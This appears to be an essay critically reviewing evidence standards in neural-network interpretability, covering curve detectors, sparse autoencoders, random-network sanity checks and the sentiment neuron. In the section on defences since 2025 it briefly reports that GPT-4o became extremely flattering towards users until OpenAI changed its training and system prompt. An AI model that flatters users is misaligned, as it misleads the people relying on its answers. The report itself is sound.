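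*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the choice between two labels matters. A neuron makes a translation system choose the masculine article "el" in Spanish. In the system's training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, so the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. If "doctor" is right, the system may be inferring gender from profession, which would be a bias, whereas if "male" is right, it is only expressing the person's gender. Finding out which label is right would require testing the neuron on sentences unlike the training data, such as ones about male nurses.

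### The Donkey Kong transistor

Researchers can also run a sound experiment and attach the wrong label to the result. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip in an early Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes its stored values or communicates with other parts of the machine. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors as the chip started up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

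First they removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. A neuroscientist might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", but they carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game.

The other methods gave similarly misleading or shallow results. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, as if they were tuned to it, but none of the five shown in the paper was directly related to brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some real connections but missed an obvious one. Another method broke the chip's activity into a few components, some of which matched its clock and the signal for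 reading or writing memory. These matches were correct, but they did little to explain how the chip processes information.

The removal experiment is causal and anyone can repeat it, so it meets most of the requirements of Leavitt and Morcos's third step. The mistake is concluding from "the game won't start without this transistor" that "this transistor is for Donkey Kong". That label would probably fail if tested on more games, and Jonas and Kording say the pattern is unlikely to generalize to them.

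The comparison with neural networks has limits. Jonas and Kording say they might have learned more from removing transistors if they had isolated a single function, for instance by making the chip repeat one calculation. Interpretability researchers can often do something similar because they can choose the inputs. The study shows how a plausible account can go wrong, but not how often this happens with neural networks.

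### The reply from weights and interventions

Defenders can reply that many claims in interpretability are easy to refute if they are false. When *Zoom In* said that the positive weights between two curve detectors lie along the curve, anyone with a copy of the network could check. They could also check a claim that patching a neuron restores a quarter of the difference between two outputs. Researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, whereas Barash could do none of this with his bluebirds.

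Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. They also argue that an explanation should match the network's intermediate steps as well as its output. For example, a network could compute 12 × 13 as 120 + 36 or as 12 + 144. Both methods give 156, but if the network uses the first, an explanation that describes the second is false. This is a good answer to the claim that explanations of networks can only be stories, but it doesn't show that the published explanations are true. Defining mechanistic interpretability to exclude unfalsifiable work also won't stop people from producing it.

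Lee and colleagues think that causal and mechanistic methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than attention heatmaps and visualizations do, because they more often produce hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. They also rate four families of methods on whether the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none passes on all three. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and fail on reproducibility. Lee and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement, not on an experiment.

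They find three common faults in causal claims about features. Intervening on one feature often changes several behaviours, so a researcher can emphasize the one that fits her label. The same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause.

Lee and colleagues also cite work by Kissane and colleagues on a feature for refusing requests. The feature came from a model's activations on chat conversations, and it failed to generalize when the model read web text. The label "refusal" therefore implied something false. Narrowing it to "refusal in conversations" would be reasonable if someone then tested the new label on conversations other than the ones that suggested it.

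## The defence of qualitative case studies

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state a precise hypothesis and then measure whether it holds. Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that a young field often isn't ready to do this. They accept measurement where it fits, but they want researchers to treat careful observation as evidence in its own right and to keep using it to check that they are interpreting their measurements correctly.

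### Why measurement can come too early

A physicist testing general relativity against a rival theory of gravity knows what both theories predict, so one well-chosen measurement can decide between them. A physicist in the 1800s who wanted to explain the Sun's energy could not have found the right explanation by comparing the ones he could think of, however carefully, because nobody had discovered nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers are more like the second physicist. Researchers in the field still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a network in terms of features at all.

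Olah and colleagues had made a related argument in *Zoom In*. Drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, they argued that interpretability had no paradigm, or common set of assumptions and methods. Researchers didn't agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Some wanted benchmarks, and others wanted to test explanations on users. Olah and colleagues suggested using the standards of natural science instead, by treating a network somewhat like an organism and making falsifiable claims about it.

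If researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider, they need data rich enough to suggest some, and summary statistics leave out most of the data. Olah and Jermyn illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly the same means, standard deviations and correlations. On a graph, one is a loosely scattered line, one is a smooth curve, and in the other two a single outlier creates the correlation or changes its size. Someone who saw only the summary statistics would have no reason to suspect that any of the datasets was a curve.

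A metric can also measure the wrong property. Olah and Jermyn complain about papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it rigorously. They compare this to what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo-cult science, which has the form of science but lacks something essential. Error bars show how precisely someone has measured the metric, but not whether it corresponds to the property. Critics have the same worry about coherence scores, which reward explanations for agreeing with common sense.

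### The sparse autoencoders with better scores

Olah and Jermyn take their example from their own team's work on SAEs. The usual way to make an SAE use few features is an L1 penalty, which pushes every active feature towards zero with the same force, however strong the feature is. This switches most features off, as intended, but it also weakens features that ought to be strong, which makes the reconstruction less accurate. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to fix this with a different penalty on a feature of strength *x*:

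(*A*/*B*) tanh(*Bx*)

The function tanh rises steeply at first, then levels off at 1. A feature on the edge of activating therefore gets about the same push towards zero as before, while a strong one gets almost none. If *B* is 1, the push on a feature of strength 3 is about 1% of the push on one near zero.

The team judged the new SAEs on two standard measures, the average number of features active at a time and how much of its ability to predict text the language model kept when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. The new SAEs offered a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that fired very often, in some cases on more than 10% of inputs. They tried many settings but couldn't fix it, so they put the method aside.

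An average could hide this. Suppose one SAE has 10,000 features that each fire on 0.5% of tokens, and another has 100 that each fire on 30% and 9,900 that each fire on 0.2%. Both average about 50 active features per token.

The example is good evidence that two respectable scores can improve while something important gets worse. It is weaker evidence that looking at features is reliable, because the team didn't measure how much harder the features were to interpret, for example with ratings from people who didn't know which SAE each feature came from. The problem the researchers saw was also easy to measure as how often each feature fires, which fits Olah and Jermyn's view that good metrics come from qualitative work.

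Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later described a new training setup that combined the tanh penalty with a rule that sets each feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. Anthropic didn't report whether the frequent features had gone away. The 2024 result therefore counts against only one way of using the penalty.

### The signal of structure

Without a significance test, a researcher needs some other way to tell whether a pattern is real. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern that can't be an artefact of measurement or come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object itself. Researchers can recognize such a pattern before they understand it, usually because it is far too complex to have arisen by chance.

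Olah and Jermyn's main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells in *Micrographia* (1665). A microscope lens can distort an image, but it can't produce rows of walled compartments. Hooke's cells would be just as real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and left them out of the book. Olah and Jermyn conclude that such patterns "hold up as notable even if they're cherry picked".

Their examples from neural networks include the weights between curve detectors, the same weights that Casper thought *Zoom In* had picked from an enormous number of candidates. The weights linking a rough curve detector to a cleaner one form a 5 × 5 grid, with the positive weights along the curve. Suppose a grid would show a particular curve by luck 1 time in 32. Among 250,000 pairs of neurons, about 7,800 would do so, and a picture of one would prove very little. But a researcher can identify ten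 of the cleaner detectors from their responses to images, without looking at the weights, and match each with a rough detector of the same orientation. If the grids were independent, the chance that all ten would show the right curve is

(1/32)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10¹⁵

The 1 in 32 figure is invented, but the example shows why the whole family is much better evidence than one striking picture. Olah and colleagues report that the pattern holds for every pair of detectors with similar orientations and rotates as the orientation changes.

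Ruling out chance isn't enough, however, as Olah and Jermyn admit in the case of saliency maps. Some of these maps look intricate, but most of their structure comes from the photograph that the network was classifying. The maps might still reveal something about the network, but showing this would take a separate argument or experiment. When a picture depends on several things, such as a network and its input, a researcher has to consider whether the pattern comes from one of the less interesting ones.

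Olah and Jermyn think another of their examples, DeepDream, passes this test. DeepDream is a Google method that alters an image to strengthen whatever a network detects in it, often filling it with eyes and animal faces. The procedure alone might explain smooth textures, but it is hard to see how it could produce a dog's face unless the network had learned something about dogs.

This condition is harder to apply than the comparison with Hooke suggests. A researcher can rule out only the sources she thinks of, and Olah and Jermyn argue that people in a young field don't know which explanations to consider. A null model, such as the same network with random weights, would help. Olah and Jermyn also warn that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, and they prefer to combine the signal of structure with other kinds of evidence.

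### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The defenders' best example is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), one of the two studies that Casper singled out as thorough. The team spent months examining ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1, though they had expected to spend a week. They chose curves partly because most researchers already accept that networks contain edge detectors, and a curve detector is only a modest step beyond that. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could make as many test images as they liked.

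The researchers claimed that the neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany curves, and that they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture. They also claimed that the neurons have no important second function and that together they cover every orientation.

The first test was feature visualization, which produced curves every time, even when the researchers pushed it to generate varied images. They then sampled photographs at random from across the whole range of one neuron's activations, because top-activating examples can mislead. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's orientation, and images without a curve. When the neuron fired strongly, the image reliably contained a curve.

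The results for weak activations were much less clear. The neuron fired in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and strong activations were so rare that most of the images classed as curves were ones where it fired weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, so it left out the usual precision-recall chart, which would have shown what share of the neuron's firings were on curves and what share of curves made it fire.

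Instead, the team weighted each activation by its strength. If a neuron fires 90 times with strength 1 and 10 times with strength 50, for example, the strong activations are 10% of its firings but about 85% of its total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the real neuron's output. The researchers thought the remaining 45% came from labelling errors and from noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

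I think this is the weakest part of the study. The researchers' evidence for labelling errors came from pictures showing which earlier neurons had driven the activation. Many of these pictures contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and he said he could no longer tell faint curves from afterimages after looking at hundreds of them. The team suggested the neuron might be better than a person at detecting curves.

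That may be true, but it also lets the team keep the label when a person saw no curve in the image. The team made the pictures by multiplying the earlier neurons' activations by their weights into the curve detector. The positive weights from early curve detectors already lie along a curve, so the pictures might show one even when the photograph barely does. If so, the pictures have the same problem as saliency maps, except that the structure comes from the weights instead of the photograph. Asking a second person to label enlarged images, again without seeing the activations, would have been a better check.

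The remaining tests are stronger. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, its response gradually fell and the response of the next one rose. They also drew artificial curves of many orientations and radii, some of which activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. These results would be hard to explain if the neurons responded to, for example, clocks, which appear in many of the top photographs. But the drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes could shift the response by several standard deviations.

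Olah and colleagues also drew evidence from the connections between neurons. They could read a curve-detection method in the incoming weights, and the outgoing weights led to neurons for shapes such as circles and spirals. They didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers worked out from InceptionV1's weights how it detects curves, then built a network by hand that uses the same method. Its curve detectors responded to artificial curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test because a vague account of curve detection wouldn't specify which weights to set. But the copy was less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture. Matching responses also can't show on their own that two networks use the same method, so the evidence that InceptionV1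 uses this one comes mainly from its weights.

### What the curve studies leave open

Olah and colleagues accept that a curve detector might occasionally respond to something other than curves, though they think any such cases must be rare or weak. Their seven arguments for curve detectors don't measure how much the network's final classifications depend on these neurons.

The team couldn't explain why the neurons also respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect it called combing. *Curve Detectors* suggests that combing may help with fur, wheel spokes or the marks on clock faces, or that it may increase contrast. It may also be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider this kind of alternative, and the team didn't claim to know which explanation was right.

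The label "curve detector" is also harder to apply one layer later. One neuron there seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded, confusingly, to curves at two other orientations. The researchers then noticed that the photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They decided it was better described as a detector of tilted circles, and acknowledged that such decisions can be subjective.

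The most serious weakness is in the claim that the ten neurons cover every orientation. The team's own plots had gaps, which it thought were filled partly by other neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the same network and found curve features at several of the missing orientations. No single neuron corresponded to these features, so studying neurons one at a time could not have revealed them. One of the two-orientation neurons also split mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. The feature for both weakened as Gorton increased the penalty on active features, which fits the suspicion that it was an error by the SAE.

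Gorton's paper is itself a collection of examples, which it describes as probably representative without trying to show this systematically. It still shows that months of careful work on one family of neurons produced an incomplete list of the network's curve detectors, though it doesn't refute the claim that the original ten neurons are curve detectors.

### From a real pattern to a correct explanation

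Hooke's cells were real, but more than 170 years later Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, still claimed that new cells form in much the same way as crystals. Olah and colleagues tell this story to defend making bold claims that may turn out to be false. It also shows how little the signal of structure can establish, since the complexity of Hooke's drawing was excellent evidence that cells existed but couldn't show how they formed. Olah and Jermyn likewise allow that people could argue over how to interpret the weights between curve detectors. Their argument addresses doubts about whether there is anything to explain, whereas the just-so story charge is about whether the explanation is right.

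Olah and colleagues defend their case studies by appealing to falsifiability. They argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. The drawback is that a claim about a small circuit covers much less than a claim about the whole network, although they hope that researchers can eventually build the larger claims out of the smaller ones. When they wrote, they hadn't yet applied this test to all their own examples. One circuit handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately before combining them, and they left editing its weights to a future article.

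The argument about unknown hypotheses is convincing for the start of an investigation, and Leavitt and Morcos agree that intuition is essential for raising questions. But the argument is a much weaker excuse for not testing a hypothesis once someone has one. "This neuron detects curves" was specific enough to test, and the team tested it with a great many measurements. The best example of qualitative research is therefore also an example of what the critics ask for.

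### Defences since 2025

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defends the field as a whole in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He responds to the objection that networks are too complex to understand by noting that biologists aren't discouraged from studying systems nobody designed. He thinks neural networks should be easier to study because they are deterministic and people built them. This is a good reason to try, but the algorithms that training produces might still be too complicated to explain usefully.

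Potts gives a more concrete answer to people who think analysis never improves anything. Zeiler and Fergus used their method for inspecting networks to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of another type of language model. A description can be useful without being complete or even entirely right.

Potts concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which at one point became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or solve the problem. Potts also wants researchers to study problems that matter instead of only toy ones, which was one of Casper's main complaints.

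Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved further towards practical tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems that bear directly on AI safety, with progress measured on proxy tasks (tasks that stand in for the real goal). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda justifies the change by arguing that researchers fool themselves very easily, so they need objective tasks to find true insights, and that even true insights may not be useful.

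David Bau, another interpretability researcher, responded to Nanda at a workshop in December 2025. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field's situation to a 17th-century transformation in glassmaking on the Venetian island of Murano. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly defends curiosity by pointing out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

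That is a good argument for letting researchers choose topics with no obvious use, but it doesn't lower the standard of evidence for what they find. Nanda's proposal has the opposite weakness, because a proxy task is also a metric, and a method can score well on it for reasons unrelated to understanding the network. The tanh penalty improved both of Anthropic's scores, and the team found the problem only by looking at the features.

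## Whether convincing patterns also appear in untrained networks

Olah and Jermyn's signal of structure has to come from the network itself. One way to check this is to apply the same method to an untrained network with random weights. If that network yields an equally persuasive explanation, the explanation isn't evidence of anything the trained network learned.

### Saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether convincing saliency maps also appear in untrained networks. These maps highlight the pixels behind a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is similar but discards negative values during the calculation, which tends to give a cleaner picture.

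In one study, researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. The gradient map changed, as it should, but the guided backpropagation map stayed the same even when every weight was random.

In the maps from two methods that multiply gradients by pixel values, the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost as soon as randomization of the weights began. The outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights, because it comes from the photograph. Similarly, in an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so its product with the gradient is zero whatever the weights are, and the map looks like a digit.

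In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorize shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, but its guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as relevant. They concluded that some popular methods don't depend on the network or on what it learned. They also pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

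Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that a random network's map may be correct. In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it. A random network that responds to whatever is in the image will produce much the same map, so the similarity is not evidence against the method.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the maps from trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group, here the espresso. For the trained network, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, while the map from a random network covered both objects. So the method does depend on the weights, at least for some tasks. But the gradient method also passed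 these tests, and they worry that the check is too weak to tell good methods from bad ones. The tests also don't show whether training had anything to do with a highlighted bird in an ordinary photograph.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. A third used the model's weights from before training.

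They trained SAEs on every version and drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature from examples of its activations. The researchers then marked tokens in passages, some that had activated the feature and some that hadn't, and asked the language model to use the label to identify the ones that had. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

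In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control did score near 0.5. It was the trained model with a token's embedding replaced by fresh noise each time the token appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

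It may seem odd that a random network contains anything to label. But suppose the activations at the input already have the form that SAEs look for, a sum of a few directions *d* with strengths *f*. Multiplying them by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wh* ≈ *Wb* + *f*₁*Wd*₁ + *f*₂*Wd*₂ + *f*₃*Wd*₃ + …

The multiplication changes the directions but not the strengths, so if *f*₁ was high only on the word "court" before, it still is. Transformers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that this kind of structure can survive them. Random networks may also add some of this structure, and they don't claim to know whether preserving or adding it matters more.

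On this account, "fires on 'court'" can be a true label for a feature of a random network, and it is easy to write and to score well with. A test of this idea used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads across different tokens. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, but it was generally lower in the random models and didn't rise.

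The trained networks therefore contained something that the random ones lacked, but the interpretability score did not reflect it. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the current title limits the criticism to the metrics. The researchers say that SAEs may still find meaningful features in trained models, and they cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. The researchers suggest that language is different because a rare word often corresponds to a concept, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare.

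### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. In one variant, the dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting values. This variant's features got an average interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It also did as well as the ordinary SAE or better at causal editing, a test of whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

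These directions were less random than they sound, however. The rule was that each direction's cosine similarity with its starting point had to be at least 0.8. A direction of length 1 that keeps 0.8 along its starting point has

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

left for whatever training prefers. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn.

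The variants with completely frozen parts are the better test, and their results are more mixed. With frozen directions, the causal editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs at the same settings. When the researchers froze the weights that determine when each feature fires, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. But frozen directions matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70 in one setting on a test of how well the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

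They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two setups, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. Like Heap and colleagues, they present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### The dead salmon

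In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the scan where activity seemed to follow the task. The analysis tested each of the scan's many small volumes, called voxels, without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance.

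In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues showed something similar with BERT, a language model from Google. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Two standard analyses seemed to detect sentiment in the random network. Several principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations, did better than chance on sentences it hadn't trained on.

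These two findings probably have different causes. Averages from 300 sentences have at most 299 principal components, and testing all of them at the 5% level would give about 15 false alarms, so the correlations could be the salmon error again. The probe's result is harder to dismiss as luck, because the researchers scored it on new sentences. But a random network still gives "wonderful" and "awful" different activations, so the probe can learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment even though the network hasn't learned to represent it.

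### A test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a hypothesis test:

1. Choose a statistic *T* that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score, *T*ₒ.
3. Make *B* copies of the network with fresh random weights and repeat the whole procedure on each one, including training a new probe. The *B* scores form the null distribution.
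4. Count the random networks that score at least *T*ₒ. If there are *k* of them, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers treats the trained network as one more draw, so *p* can never be zero. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Suppose a probe on one layer of a language model recognizes legal text with 84% accuracy on 1,000 passages, where guessing would give 50%. Luck couldn't plausibly explain the difference. But if probes on three of 20 untrained networks with random weights also reach 84%, then *p* = 4/21, or about 0.19, and the researcher has little evidence that training helped. If a probe on a later layer reaches 93% and none of those on the untrained networks do, *p* is 0.048.

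Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks. In the first, which again used IMDb sentiment, they compared the trained BERT with 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model scored far above chance, but none scored significantly better than the random copies. The trained model's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, so the result is only weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. It does show that comparing a model only with chance can be misleading.

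The second task was to identify parts of speech. Only the middle layers still beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings. The test measures what training added, which can be much less than what a layer contains.

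The third task repeated an earlier experiment on whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. Probes on the final layer of the random networks explained about 38% of the variation in location, but the trained model did significantly better in its last layers, by about 25 standard deviations. This supports the claim that the model learned geographic information in training, though comparing the probe only with guessing would have exaggerated how much it learned.

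### Causal abstraction and unlimited maps

Interventions don't automatically prevent the problem. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and tests whether the network carries it out. Suppose she thinks a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. Given 2 + 3 + 4, the network should represent 5 somewhere in its activations. She also runs 1 + 6 + 4, copies the activations she thinks represent 7 into the first run, and predicts that the answer will change from 9 to 11. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true.

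To know which part to copy, she needs an alignment map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if nothing limits how complicated this map can be, because an unlimited map can work like a lookup table. If different inputs produce different activations, the map can assign each set of activations whatever value the algorithm would have computed. If some set of activations produces each answer, the map can also choose the one that makes an intervention succeed. The intervention then succeeds because the map computes what the researcher thinks the network computes.

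In experiments, non-linear maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights. Most published work avoids unrestricted maps because it assumes that networks represent information linearly, as directions. Méloux and colleagues describe the result as a proof that existing causal abstraction methods can in general explain random networks, but this is too broad because the proof needs an unrestricted map. The linear assumption may be wrong, but relaxing it to look for information stored in other ways makes it easier for any algorithm to fit. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

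### Why passing the test is a low bar

A positive result in a random network isn't necessarily false, as the word features and the film reviews show. Whether it is a problem depends on the claim. A layer of a random network can contain information about sentiment, but the network can't have learned to represent it, so a researcher who claims that BERT learned to represent sentiment needs to run the same test on an untrained network.

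An explanation can pass the untrained-network control and still be wrong. The "Donkey Kong transistor" would pass easily, because a chip with random wiring couldn't start any of the games, so it would have no transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong. The effect of removing the transistor depends on the chip's real design, but the label is still wrong. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the removal of dead-salmon results a very low bar, since several incompatible explanations, such as different circuits, can fit the same trained network.

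The choice of null model matters too. Randomizing all the weights removes everything the network learned, so almost any effect of training can produce a significant result. A stricter comparison might randomize only one block or use a partly trained checkpoint. A researcher who claims a layer represents legal text could compare it with the same layer in a checkpoint that has learned word frequencies but little else. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting which null model a study used because each one tests something different.

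### The weights between curve detectors

Olah and Jermyn warned that the structure in a saliency map can come from the photograph rather than the network. Features that fire on single words can likewise be orderly because text is orderly, so the warning also applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many recent case studies depend on.

The weights between curve detectors are much less likely to show convincing patterns in an untrained network. A researcher can read them without showing the network any image, so a pattern in them can't come from an input image. In an untrained copy of InceptionV1, they would be random numbers, and a 5 × 5 grid of them would look like static.

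There is one possible loophole. Researchers usually find curve detectors by their responses, which depend on the incoming weights. Even in a random network, the neuron that responds most to a particular curve will tend to have weights that lie slightly along it. But this effect is small. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons, each with 2,500 random incoming weights. The best match to any given pattern will be about three standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a correlation of only

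3/√2500 = 0.06

That is too faint to explain the clear curves in the published grids, or the way they rotate from one detector to the next, so the pattern almost certainly comes from training.

The photographs that most activate each detector are weaker evidence on their own. Sorting a million photographs by almost any fixed calculation on their pixels tends to put similar ones together, so a neuron with random weights might also have top examples that seem to share a theme. Running the same photographs through a randomized InceptionV1 would show how often this happens.

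## Whether labels for neurons and features predict new inputs

Even when a neuron's top examples share a theme because of something the network learned, a label that correctly describes the theme may fail on other inputs. The examples show only what the neuron responds to most strongly, but people read the label as a description of what it does in general.

A label can be tested on new inputs by treating it as a prediction that the neuron will fire on every input that fits the label and on no others. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron fires. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on such inputs.

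### Twenty good examples of a poor label

Suppose a researcher's million passages include 5,000 legal ones. Her neuron fires on 20,000 passages, of which 4,000 are legal. For the label "fires on legal text",

precision = 4,000 / 5,000 = 80%

recall = 4,000 / 20,000 = 20%

If the neuron's strongest responses are all to contracts and judgments, its twenty top examples all fit the label, even though 16,000 of its 20,000 firings are on something else. Even if firings are weighted by strength, and the neuron responds three times as strongly to legal passages as to other text on average, legal passages account for only 12,000 of its 28,000 units of activity, or 43%.

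Reading twenty firings drawn at random would have taken no longer than reading the top twenty. About four of them would have been legal, and the chance of all twenty being legal is 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion.

### The sentiment neuron

One of the best-known labels is "sentiment", given to a neuron in a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). They used a simple classifier to predict whether a review was favourable from the values of the network's 4,096 neurons at the end of the review. On film reviews from IMDB, the sentiment neuron alone gave 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096. They suggested that this neuron held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

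This was stronger evidence than most labels have, because the accuracy was measured on a whole test set. Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron at a positive or negative value while the network generated reviews. The reviews were favourable or unfavourable accordingly, though some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the same neuron on four sets of reviews. They trained classifiers on all the neurons, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on everything except the sentiment neuron:

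| Reviews | All neurons | Sentiment neuron alone | All except the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 91.8% | 88.5% | 91.9% |
| Film reviews, short (MR) | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Product reviews (CR) | 91.4% | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 92.3% | 91.5% | 91.8% |

Removing the neuron made almost no difference. Classifiers trained on 100 neurons chosen at random also beat it more often than not on the single-sentence reviews. These results refute the claim that one neuron held almost all the information, but they are only weak evidence against the label. The neuron gets 85–91% of reviews right, so it clearly tracks something close to sentiment, and needing about 100 random neurons to match it makes it look more unusual. The removal was also milder than an ordinary ablation. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier without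 the neuron, which shows that other neurons carry the same information but not whether the network uses this one to generate text.

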